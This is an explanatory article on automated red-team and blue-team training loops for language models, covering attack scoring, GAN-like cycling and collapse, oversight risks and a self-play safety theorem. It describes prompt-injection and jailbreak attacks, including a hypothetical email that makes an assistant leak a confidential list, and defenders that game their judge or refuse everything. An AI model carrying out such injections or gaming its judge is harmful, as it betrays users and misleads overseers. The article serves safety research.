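# Oversight risks when automated red teams and blue teams train against each other

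## How an automated attack and defence loop works

Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to the 1960s, when the US military used Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. In computer security, a blue team defends the system and fixes the weaknesses the red team finds. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, adopted both terms. At first, people did the work. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) published 38,961 attacks from an early manual effort at Anthropic.

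Models now do much of the work of attack and defence. An automated red team writes attacks, an automated blue team learns to resist them, and both train on the results of each exchange. The loop is closed when attacks train the defence and the defence shapes the next attacks without a human decision between rounds.

Most of these attacks are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as explaining how to steal someone's identity. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or web page, that diverts the model from its user's task. The person typing a jailbreak wants the bad result, whereas the user is usually the victim of a prompt injection.

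A loop has three parts. The attacker is the model or agent that generates attacks. The defender is the model, or the filter in front of a model, that developers train to resist those attacks. The judge is the model or rule that decides whether an attack succeeded. The judge can be as simple as a few lines of code that look for a social security number in the reply, an example that Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) mention in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. It can also be a language model. The judge in a system called Self-RedTeam, as *MAGIC* (2026) describes it, labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the defender refused.

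The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. It depends on the attacker and the judge as much as on the defender, so a figure quoted for a defender alone means little. Counting rules also differ. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) counts a test case as broken if at least one attack on it works. Under this rule, an attacker that succeeds in 10% of attempts will break 41% of cases if it gets five independent attempts at each.

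### One round, step by step

In a hypothetical example, the defender is a firm's assistant that reads staff email and writes summaries. The attacker's goal is to make the assistant reveal a confidential customer list, and it is only allowed to write the text of a single incoming email. The attacker writes four versions of the email. The assistant ignores two of them and summarises the inbox as usual. It responds to the third by mentioning that a customer list exists. The fourth looks like routine business, and the assistant copies half the list into its reply.

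Next the judge scores the four responses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, use a scale that will do here. It runs from 1, a safe refusal or redirection, to 5, a complete failure, and the score fixes the reward of both sides:

attacker's reward = (score − 1) / 4

defender's reward = (5 − score) / 4

The two rewards always add up to 1, so whatever one side gains the other loses. If the scores in a round are 1, 1, 2 and 4, the attacker receives 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75, and the defender receives 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.25. If the developer counts a score of 4 or more as a successful attack, the attack success rate for this round is 25%.

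Reinforcement learning then updates both models. Each output receives a score, and the update adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The attacker becomes more likely to write emails like the routine-looking one that worked, though it receives no explanation of why it worked. The defender becomes less likely to leak the list. In the next round the defender meets more routine-looking emails, and the success rate may go up or down depending on which side learned more.

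Both models' training depends on the judge's scores. If the judge had missed the copied names and given that last response a 1, the attacker would have received no reward for an attack that worked, and the defender would have received full reward for a leak. Both updates would then have moved the models in the wrong direction, and the recorded attack success rate would have been zero.

The defender can also score well easily by refusing everything. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) guarded against this by scoring each response for helpfulness as well as safety. In one example, a curt refusal scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, and was left out of the training data. An answer that called tax evasion illegal and listed legal ways to pay less tax scored 0.91 and 0.85, and was included.

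### Three ways to arrange the training

Developers have arranged this exchange in three ways, and the order in which they took them up is roughly the history of the field.

The simplest arrangement trains only the attacker, against a frozen defender whose weights stay fixed. Perez and colleagues used this arrangement in 2022. Their defender was a chatbot with 280 billion weights, their attacker came from the same underlying model, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive replies acted as judge. Before any attack training, they prompted the attacker to produce half a million questions, of which 3.7% (18,444) drew an offensive reply. They then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, including a penalty for straying from the original model to prevent it from settling on one kind of question. With the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive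 reply, but 78% contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to keep asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible.

Perez and colleagues did not repair the chatbot in that experiment, but they proposed repairs for people to make, such as deleting a joke about dyslexia that occurred 546 times in the training text. They called fixing failures before an adversary finds them "blue teaming". They also suggested training the attacker and defender jointly, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them.

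Ge and colleagues, at Meta, trained an attacker model and a defender model against each other in rounds. In each round the attacker wrote new prompts modelled on its earlier successes, the defender answered them, and two reward models (models trained to imitate human ratings) scored the answers. The researchers then trained the attacker on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers and the defender on the answers that were both safe and helpful, and began the next round with the updated models. The attacks succeeded 30% of the time in the first round and 10% in the fourth. By then the defender failed so rarely that the loop was running short of training data, and the researchers stopped it.

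On a separate set of test prompts, violations fell by 84.7% according to the reward model (from 31.4% of responses to 4.8%) and by 53.7% according to human raters (from 17.2% to 8.0%). The human raters flagged fewer responses than the reward model before training, but more afterwards. This suggests that the defender may have learned to satisfy the reward model, but the evidence is weak because the reward model also undercounted the failures of ChatGPT and GPT-4 by a similar margin, and neither of those had trained against it.

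Diao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEAS*, ran three alternating rounds with a different kind of update, which compares a better output with a worse one and shifts probability towards the better. Attacker and defender both started from Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and the defender began with no safety training. Afterwards the researchers set every version of the attacker against every version of the defender. These are the attack success rates, rounded:

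| | Defender at start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker at start | 55% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| Attacker after round 1 | 88% | 59% | 15% | 7% |
| Attacker after round 2 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 25% |
| Attacker after round 3 | 95% | 97% | 93% | 74% |

Each row of the table shows the defender improving against a given attacker. The last column shows that the final defender fails 3% of the time against one attacker and 74% of the time against another. On a static test, which replays a fixed list of attacks, the defender's failure rate fell from 62% at the start to 7% at the end. But the newest attacker beat the newest defender more often at the end than at the start.

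Diao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, and described the results as consistent. That is fair for defenders facing old attackers, but the newest attacker's success rate against the newest defender fell from 33% to 1% with the smaller model, so the same method favoured the attacker in one run and the defender in the other. Training in separate rounds did seem to matter, since a defender that received all three rounds of data in a single update failed 27% of the static test, compared with 7% for the one trained on each round in turn.

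Since 2025, much of the research has turned to simultaneous training, in which both sides update at every step. This is a form of self-play, in which a model trains against itself, its earlier versions or models that learn alongside it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes two separate models that learn at the same time. Self-RedTeam uses a single model for both roles, according to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), and so does Wang and colleagues' system. A drawback of single-model designs is that the resulting defender has also been rewarded for writing jailbreaks. OpenAI's GPT-Red, by contrast, is a separate attacker trained against a population of defenders.

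Simultaneous training needs more extra measures than its descriptions suggest. Wang and colleagues keep a pool of the model's past failures and return to them until the model handles them, because a model that sees only new attacks may forget how to handle old ones. *Learning to Attack and Defend* gives the attacker preliminary training because the defender can otherwise dominate.

### Why developers close the loop, and how far

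The main reason to automate the loop is that people are slow. Ge and colleagues report that more than 350 people red-teamed Meta's Llama 2-Chat, collecting 14 batches of prompts over several months. A Chinese news report on Anthropic's automated attacker Anvil, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), mentions a bug bounty on a biological-safety filter in which testers spent over seven weeks and 430 hours. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three others.

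The other reason for automating attacks is to produce enough training data. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but training a model out of it takes many varied examples, and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) states that human exercises cannot supply them in the volume and diversity required. Diao and colleagues' loop produced 125,000 judged exchanges per round. Automated attackers also produce different attacks from human ones. Of the 100 phrases that Perez and colleagues linked most strongly to offensive replies, 37 did not occur in a comparable dataset written with human adversaries.

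An automated loop does not necessarily work better than human red teaming, and in the early experiments it did worse. Human raters flagged 8.0% of responses from the defender that Ge and colleagues trained, compared with 4.2% from Llama 2-Chat, which people had tested heavily. The model that Diao and colleagues trained also did slightly worse than a model of the same size that had gone through extensive expert red teaming. Automated attackers have improved a good deal since, but the original argument for automation was cost and volume.

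A loop can be more or less closed, depending on how many decisions people leave to the models. People most often keep the choice of goals. Ge and colleagues started from about 2,400 hand-collected prompts, and Wang and colleagues started from 5,000 harmful goals in existing collections. But models can also generate the goals. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes using GPT-4T to brainstorm them for an attacker.

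People also choose the judge, then usually let it run on its own. Diao and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, an off-the-shelf safety classifier, and recommend adding human evaluation or a specialised judge when applying their method to a particular field.

The selection of training data is harder to classify as automated or manual. A threshold determines which examples are used, but people set it and may change the rules midway. Ge and colleagues found too few good answers in their first round, so they had the defender write more with a safety reminder in front of each prompt. In their last round, they sampled several answers per prompt for the same reason. Their loop ran automatically within each round, but engineers adjusted it between rounds, so it was not strictly closed.

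Developers can judge for themselves when to stop the loop, as Ge and colleagues did, or set a limit in advance, such as the maximum number of steps in Wang and colleagues' algorithm. Releases can also follow a rule. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk, presents a filter that agents attack continuously. The filter is retrained on verified failures, and a new version ships only if it still catches enough harmful prompts and wrongly blocks few enough legitimate ones. In a system like that, people may set these thresholds once and never review an individual version.

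An agent can also take over the repair work. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol had 12 hours to restore safety behaviour that others had removed from a small model. The agent wrote the training examples, trained a series of candidates and chose which one to submit. Skye and Eam supplied the goal and the test questions, and withheld 337 of those questions until the agent had made its final choice. The experiment covers only the defence half of a loop, since it used a fixed set of questions instead of a trained attacker, but it shows how little of that half still requires a person.

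### What an overseer needs

A team lead, a company's safety board or an outside regulator is still responsible for the loop. The overseer needs to know how strong the attacker is, how well the defence works and what happened during training, and needs to be able to stop the loop. Each of these requirements can fail in a different way.

Each round of training can make the attacker stronger without anyone having decided that it should. This risk is called capability ratcheting. Diao and colleagues trained their attacker only against their own small defender, but during training its success rate rose from 16% to 66% against GPT-4 and from 6% to 57% against Llama3-70B, a much larger model than the defender. An overseer who watches only the defender's scores will not see this growth.

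The table above shows that a defence's results can mislead, since a developer could truthfully have reported 3%, 7% or 74% for the same model. The two sides may also cycle through the same attacks and defences, or the attacker may come to rely on one trick, as with the invisible questions, so that the defender learns to resist little else. Or a defence may work only against the opponent it trained with. In all these cases, the loop's own metrics can look good while the defender remains easy for a new attacker to beat.

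An overseer needs an audit trail, meaning records from which an outsider can reconstruct what each side did, what was learned from it and who approved it. Diao and colleagues drew about 4,800 pairs from each batch of 125,000 exchanges to train the attacker and 2,000 to train the defender. A developer who keeps only those pairs cannot show what the judge rejected or got wrong, but keeping everything produces more records than anyone will read, even in a small academic experiment like this one, which had three rounds.

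Stopping is easiest with alternating rounds, which have a natural pause after each update. Simultaneous training has no such pause, so developers need to build one in, along with a criterion for using it and a person with the authority to do so. Ge and colleagues stopped because attacks succeeded too rarely to learn from, but that criterion would not stop a loop whose attacker kept improving. What the loop has produced also remains after training stops. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* notes that the attacker "becomes a reusable tool" and recommends keeping attack prompts, training records and saved copies of the model in controlled settings. That precaution covers the tools a developer knows about, but a loop can also produce templates or attack methods that nobody specified. Stopping the loop does not recover any that have already left the developer's control.

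## Why two learners can cycle or collapse instead of improving

Researchers trained neural networks against each other long before they applied the idea to red teaming, and the best-studied case comes from image generation. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a network called the generator turns random noise into images, and another called the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), who introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In symbols, the two networks play this game:

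min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, z is random noise, G(z) is the fake that the generator makes from it, D(·) is the discriminator's probability that an image is real, and E is an average over many examples. V is high when the discriminator assigns high probabilities to real images and low ones to fakes. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it.

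The game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that at this point the generator reproduces the real data exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image. They also proved that training reaches this equilibrium if the networks can represent any function, the discriminator reaches its best response at every step, and each update changes the generator's output distribution directly rather than the weights that produce it. Real training does not meet these conditions. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves took one discriminator step per generator step and defended the method by its results.

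### A game with two numbers

Even a GAN with one weight per network can have an equilibrium that training fails to reach. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) describes such a GAN, called the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at the point 0. The generator has a single weight, θ, and puts all its fakes at the point θ. The discriminator has a single weight, ψ, and gives a point x the score ψx. In its simplest form, the objective is the product θψ, which the generator lowers and the discriminator raises. The equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the fakes coincide with the data and the discriminator gives every point the same score.

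Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) worked through this product game in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*. The slope of θψ is ψ in the generator's direction and θ in the discriminator's. If both sides take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the updates are:

new θ = θ − ηψ

new ψ = ψ + ηθ

To find the new distance from equilibrium, square both lines and add them. The terms −2ηθψ and +2ηθψ cancel, which leaves:

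(new θ)² + (new ψ)² = (1 + η²)(θ² + ψ²)

So the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step, unless the learners start at the equilibrium. This happens even though each side follows its own gradient correctly. With η = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1, the squared distance after 100 steps is 1.01 to the power 100, or about 2.70, and the distance is about 1.64.

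The path spirals outward from θ = 1 and ψ = 0. The discriminator's weight grows, which pushes the fakes towards the data, and after 16 steps they almost coincide (θ is about −0.03). But ψ is now about 1.08, so the next steps push the fakes away on the other side. By step 32 they are further from the data than at the start, so a developer who trained for 32 steps would have a much worse generator than one who stopped at 16.

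Smaller steps slow the outward drift but do not bring the two weights to the equilibrium. Mescheder and colleagues proved that even with infinitely small steps, the weights circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance.

Alternating the updates helps more, because the discriminator then responds to the generator's new position instead of its old one. The spiral becomes a closed orbit, which neither grows nor shrinks. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that most people who train GANs alternate updates, although much of the theory is about simultaneous ones.

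A gradient penalty goes further by penalizing the discriminator for having a steep slope. In this game, that means adding (γ/2)ψ² to its loss, where γ sets the strength. The discriminator's update becomes new ψ = ψ + η(θ − γψ), and the extra term acts as friction. Gidel and colleagues studied another remedy, extrapolation, in which both sides compute where their next step would take them and then update using the gradient at that point. The table applies each rule from the same starting point, with η = 0.1.

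| Update rule | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 |
| Alternating | 1.02 |
| Extrapolation | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous, with a gradient penalty (γ = 1) | less than 0.01 |

The Dirac-GAN has only two parameters, and it proves only that training can fail in this way. Other researchers had already shown that ordinary GAN training converges near the equilibrium when the data are spread smoothly enough. Mescheder and colleagues argue that image data are not spread this smoothly, but their proof for the gradient penalty in larger networks also covers only runs that start near the equilibrium. Still, the problem has persisted despite several attempts to remove it. Two popular variants, WGAN and WGAN-GP, fail to converge on the Dirac-GAN when the discriminator gets a fixed number of steps per generator step. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline*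 (2025) reports that a newer objective also cycles on the Dirac-GAN without a penalty.

### Mode collapse and the repetitive attacker

GANs can also fail by producing too little variety. A mode is a cluster of similar examples, such as pictures of the same digit, and in mode collapse the generator covers only a few modes. Goodfellow and colleagues called an early version "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns many different noise inputs into the same image. They warned that this happens when the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator. The generator gets its best score against a frozen discriminator by producing the single most convincing fake every time.

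An attacker faces the same incentive. Suppose one style of email extracts the confidential list from the assistant in 90% of attempts and another in 60%. An attacker that maximises its success rate will send only the first, although the defender needs to learn about both. The questions about being invisible in Perez and colleagues' experiment were an early example of this narrowing.

Later attackers have done the same with better attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that its attacker settled on a narrow set of framings. This may explain why the defender that trained against it failed on about 2% of one standard set of test prompts but on 24–26% of a set of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks.

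The obvious remedy is to reward variety, but it matters how the developer measures it. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), the RL-Hammer system rewards attack texts for differing from one another in wording or in a numerical representation of meaning, while the PISmith system encourages randomness in word choice. *Learning to Attack and Defend* tried the second approach, which increased variety slightly and was hard to tune. Another method kept word choice random but left the attacker's dominant strategy unchanged. Two emails can have no sentence in common and still both pose as an urgent request from the boss. The paper concludes that the reward probably has to measure differences in strategy, which is harder to automate because somebody has to define what counts as a different strategy.

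Goodfellow and colleagues' warning suggests continually updating the opponent as another remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who built Self-RedTeam, found in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that attacks stayed more varied when the defender learned too. But the attacker in *Learning to Attack and Defend* lost variety even though its defender was learning, and Wallace and colleagues often saw collapse in early self-play runs with a single defender. A defender that keeps learning will eventually block the attack used most, but the attacker may then switch to repeating another.

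### Beating the latest opponent without getting better

When the attacker switches to a new attack, the outcome depends on whether the defender still resists the old ones. Rock-paper-scissors shows the worst case. Suppose a learner's first version always plays rock, and each later version is trained only to beat the one before it. The second version always plays paper, the third always plays scissors, and the fourth always plays rock. Each new version wins every game against its predecessor, so the training record shows only wins, even though the fourth version is identical to the first. The equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, but training only against the latest opponent gives the learner no incentive to settle there.

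The email assistant could cycle in the same way. Suppose the attacker has two styles, forged invoices and friendly notes from a colleague. The defender trains on invoices and becomes wary of them, so the attacker switches to notes. The defender then trains on notes and, with no invoices in its new data, stops being wary of invoices, so the attacker goes back to them. The attack success rate rises and falls with every switch, just as it would if the attacker were finding new weaknesses and the defender were fixing them permanently.

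Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) gave a precise account of the difference in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. Write φ(v, w) for the probability that agent v beats agent w, minus ½, so that a positive score means v is the favourite. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a transitive game, an agent that improves against one opponent improves against all of them. A game is cyclic, like rock-paper-scissors, if every agent's scores average to zero across the population, so any gain against one opponent comes with a loss against another. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

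*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the idea to language-model alignment, shows how to calculate the split. An agent's rating is its average score against the population, and the cyclic part is whatever the ratings don't explain. For example, in a population of three agents, if A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%, subtracting 50% from each win rate gives scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Averaging each agent's scores, with a zero for playing itself, gives A a rating of 0.067 and B and C ratings of −0.033 each.

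| Match | Score | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B against C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C against A | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

A is slightly better overall than the other agents, but the results depend mostly on which agents are paired, as in rock-paper-scissors. A developer who replaced A with C because C beats A would end up with a weaker agent overall.

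Most games have both a transitive part and a cyclic part. Self-play relies on the transitive part, because it assumes that a version that beats the last one also beats those before it. *A-PSRO* (2023) observes that gradient-following methods often stagnate in the cyclic part. In two resource-allocation games with strong cycles, Balduzzi and colleagues found that training against a whole population did much better than self-play.

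The theorem covers only symmetric games, in which both players choose from the same set of strategies. Balduzzi and colleagues exclude GANs for that reason, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to attackers and defenders either, because their roles are not interchangeable. A developer can make the game symmetric by treating an attacker and a defender as one team and having two teams play twice, so that each team's attacker faces the other team's defender, but the result then rates teams rather than defenders.

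Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) counted cycles in *Digital Red Queen* using Core War, a 1980s game in which small programs share a simulated computer's memory and each survives by making the others crash. In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and revised programs to find one that did well against earlier winners. The researchers counted a cycle wherever program A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. They found 77% fewer cycles when each new program faced the winners of up to ten previous rounds than when it faced only the last winner. But even the programs that faced only the last winner got better, over the rounds, against human-written programs they had not encountered before, so cycles do not rule out progress.

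Playing saved versions of both sides against one another can reveal a cycle that a single success-rate curve cannot show. In Diao and colleagues' table in the previous section, each attacker's success rate fell or barely changed from one defender to the next. If the defender had been forgetting, an early attacker would have done better against a late defender than against an earlier one. This looks like a mostly transitive game, although three rounds leave little time for a cycle to develop.

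### Forgetting and the loss of a learning signal

Researchers who simulate evolution met these problems in competitive coevolution, where two populations of programs evolve by competing against each other. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) lists the standard failures. Besides cycling and overspecialisation, they include forgetting, in which a population loses the ability to beat an opponent it once beat, and disengagement, in which the contest becomes too one-sided to learn from.

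*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) reports that earlier experiments in competitive co-evolution had shown no evidence of long-term general progress, and that biologists have observed similar cycles among wild side-blotched lizards.

Some researchers see the oscillation as a benefit. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) describes a simulated battle between an attacker and a team of defenders, in which the defenders' survival time rose and fell during training. It argues that the oscillation prevents forgetting, because the attacker can return to an old strategy as soon as the defenders stop guarding against it. As evidence, it reports that when one side stopped adapting, the other soon stopped developing new strategies.

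This is a good argument for keeping both sides learning, but a weaker defence of cycling. The attacker can exploit a lost skill only after the defender has lost it, and the developer releases a single version of the defender with whatever gaps it has at the time. If the attacker has not returned to forged invoices recently, training has not tested whether that version still resists them.

The usual precaution against forgetting is to keep training against old opponents. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did this for both sides while training a tool-using AI agent to resist prompt injections. The agent completed its task without falling for an attack 51.7% of the time when each side faced only its current opponent, and 54.1% when both sides also faced old ones. The comparison rests on a single run, so the gain may be partly chance. Even with old opponents, attacks still succeeded about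 26% of the time. That rate fell to 0.2% only after the defender was trained to imitate successful examples from stronger models. Old opponents seem worth including, but they contributed little of the improvement in this experiment.

Disengagement has a simple mathematical cause. Balduzzi and colleagues explain it with the Elo formula, which chess uses to turn a difference in ratings into a probability of winning:

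P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

With the constant α set to 1, a small improvement in v's rating raises its chance of winning by a quarter of that amount when the two sides are rated equally. If v is already 5 points ahead, it wins 99.3% of the time, and the same improvement has about one-fortieth of the effect. The stronger side then has almost nothing to gain, and the weaker side gets almost no reward for a small improvement.

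GANs run into this at the start of training, when the discriminator spots every fake. Goodfellow and colleagues addressed it by having the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). Both objectives push the fakes in the same direction, but when a standard discriminator gives a fake a 1% chance of being real, the signal to the generator is 99 times as strong under the new one.

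For language models, the training signal can disappear completely. *Learning to Attack and Defend* uses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model makes several attempts at the same goal and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. If the defender refuses every attempt, or if all of them succeed equally well, every reward equals the average and the attacker learns nothing.

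A new attacker is especially likely to get stuck like this, because refusing a clumsy attack is easier than inventing a good one. Training against a weak attacker produces a weak defender, and the low attack success rate during such a run can be mistaken for safety. *Learning to Attack and Defend* gives its attacker preliminary training. Without it, the finished defender failed on 32% of one set of jailbreaks instead of 22%, though results varied so much between the three runs that the size of the difference is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues also prepared their attacker, by having it imitate successful attacks from other models.

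### How far the analogy carries

Images vary continuously, so a GAN's generator can use the discriminator's gradient to adjust each pixel. Text is discrete, and a language model trained as an attacker by reinforcement learning gets only a score for each attempt. The growth factor of 1 + η² therefore does not predict how a red-team loop will behave. But cycling does not depend on gradients. The Core War programs were text written by a language model and selected by their results, and they still formed cycles.

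A more important difference is that the discriminator in a GAN is both opponent and judge, so the generator's target moves whenever the discriminator learns. In a red-team loop, the judge is usually separate and fixed. Liu and colleagues, for instance, describe a game in which a reward model scores each exchange between −1 and 1, and the defender tries to raise the score while the attacker tries to lower it. A defender whose answers to every possible prompt scored well would do well against every attacker. A fixed judge therefore gives the defender a stable goal, which a purely cyclic game like rock-paper-scissors lacks because no strategy beats all the others. Training may still not reach that goal, and a defender with limited capacity or a poor memory could cycle along the way.

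The rewards often differ too. The GAN objective and the product game are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, but Zhang and colleagues' game is not. Their defender gets 1 for finishing its task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without finishing and −1 for falling for an attack, while the attacker gets 1 for a success and at most 0.05 for a failure. When an attack fails, the defender can still raise its own reward by finishing the task, without lowering the attacker's, so part of its training is not a contest. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* also uses a non-zero-sum game.

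Both sides also start from capable language models, whereas a GAN's generator starts out producing noise. This probably helps. Wallace and colleagues started from strong reasoning models and report stable training. But a capable model is not necessarily close to the equilibrium, where Mescheder and colleagues' proof applies, and two capable models can still be badly matched.

Finally, many developers penalise each model for straying from its starting point, as Perez and colleagues did with their attacker. The usual choice is a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities for each word move away from those of the original. Liu and colleagues use one, and so does *Learning to Attack and Defend*. It resembles the friction in the Dirac-GAN, but it pulls a model towards its starting point, whereas the gradient penalty pulls the discriminator towards its equilibrium.

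Suppose the product game starts again at θ = 1 and ψ = 0, but each side is now penalised for its squared distance from its own starting value, with a strength of γ = 0.5. The two sides now spiral inwards and come to rest at θ = 0.2 and ψ = 0.4, which is 0.45 from the equilibrium. The training curves would be flat, and a developer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the two sides had solved the game.

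Stability has varied in practice. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* had trouble with GRPO, but acknowledges that better settings or rewards might have fixed it. *Learning to Attack and Defend* made GRPO work, and both sides' rewards levelled off after about 500 steps, but its attacker still ended up repeating a few framings.

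## The safety guarantee for self-play language models and its conditions

Liu and colleagues proved that if training settles exactly at a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every prompt. They used this result to motivate Self-RedTeam, a system in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The proof is short and easy to check. It also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt and that the judge is right.

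### One model in both roles

In each round of Self-RedTeam, the model first gets instructions to act as the attacker and rewrites a seed prompt. It then gets instructions to act as the defender and responds to the rewritten prompt. In both roles it reasons privately before it writes, so only the finished text passes to the other role. The defender cannot read the attacker's plan, even though both roles use the same weights.

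Half the seeds are harmful requests, such as one for a program that deletes government files. The other half are harmless requests that resemble them, such as one for a program that reads public government files. The attacker tries to make the harmful ones look innocent and the harmless ones look suspicious. Without the harmless half, the defender could win every round by refusing.

A classifier called WildGuard usually acts as judge. The defender gains a fixed amount if its response is harmless and loses the same amount if it is harmful. It also gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker gets the negative of both. If each amount is 1 point, the defender's total is:

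| Judge's label for the prompt | Defender refuses | Defender answers safely | Defender answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both roles also earn a smaller reward outside this contest for following the required format, and the attacker earns another for preserving the seed's intent.

Liu and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and tested them on 14 safety benchmarks. They report that attack success fell by up to 95%. A fall of that size occurred on an easy test, where Llama-3.1-8B's failures on plain harmful requests went from 6.3% to 0.3%. Improvements were also large on WildJailbreak, a collection of synthetic jailbreaks, but many jailbreaks still worked. Llama-3.1-8B's failures fell from 67.5% to 21.4%, and the three Qwen models started between 74% and 87% and ended between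 37% and 54%.

Self-RedTeam's attacks were also 17.8% more varied in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a frozen defender. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics, one tactic made up 86.3% of the frozen-opponent attacker's output, while none made up more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's.

The variety of attacks in self-play improved the defender on one test but not on another. A 14-billion-parameter defender failed on 50.5% of WildJailbreak after training on a fixed set of attacks, compared with 37.2% after self-play. On the "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, the failure rates were nearly equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%.

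### The theorem

The proof uses a simpler reward than the table above. An unsafe response scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a refusal scores exactly 0. Write r(y, D(y)) for the score when defender D responds to prompt y, and V(A, D) for the average score when attacker A chooses the prompts. The defender wants V to be high and the attacker wants it low. Theorem 1 states that if (A\*, D\*) is a Nash equilibrium, then

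r(y, D\*(y)) ≥ 0 for every prompt y.

To see why, suppose that D\* gives an unsafe response to some prompt y₀. Against an attacker that sent only y₀, D\* would score −1. The equilibrium attacker A\* must do at least as well, or it would gain by switching, so V(A\*, D\*) ≤ −1. But a defender that refused everything would score 0 against A\*. D\* could therefore gain by switching to constant refusal, which contradicts the assumption that it was at equilibrium, so no such prompt exists.

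All the work is done by the option to refuse: a player who can always claim a draw never has to accept a loss.

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, but language models usually sample from many. For a sampling defender, the same argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least zero. Suppose a borderline prompt gets a safe, useful answer worth 0.5 nine times in ten and an unsafe answer worth −1 the tenth time. The average is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35, so an attacker that can get 0 elsewhere has no reason to send that prompt. The defender can therefore be at equilibrium and still answer it unsafely 10% of the time. This cannot happen when refusal is the best safe response, because any chance of an unsafe answer would make the average negative.

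The rewards that Self-RedTeam actually uses close this gap, at least in theory. In the table, every prompt has a response worth 2 points, and no response is worth more. A defender that always chose that response would score 2 against any attacker, so an equilibrium defender must also average 2 on every prompt, which it can do only by choosing that response every time. At equilibrium, the defender therefore refuses every prompt the judge labels harmful and safely answers all others, which is a stronger guarantee than the theorem provides.

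### Stopping short of equilibrium

Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. An approximate equilibrium would still be useful. Suppose that neither side could improve its average score by more than ε by switching strategy. Constant refusal scores 0, so V(A\*, D\*) is at least −ε, and no single prompt can lower the average score more than ε below V(A\*, D\*). Every prompt therefore averages at least −2ε. In the simplified game, a harmful prompt for which refusal is the best safe response then draws an unsafe answer with probability at most 2ε. If ε is 0.05, no such prompt succeeds more than 10% of the time.

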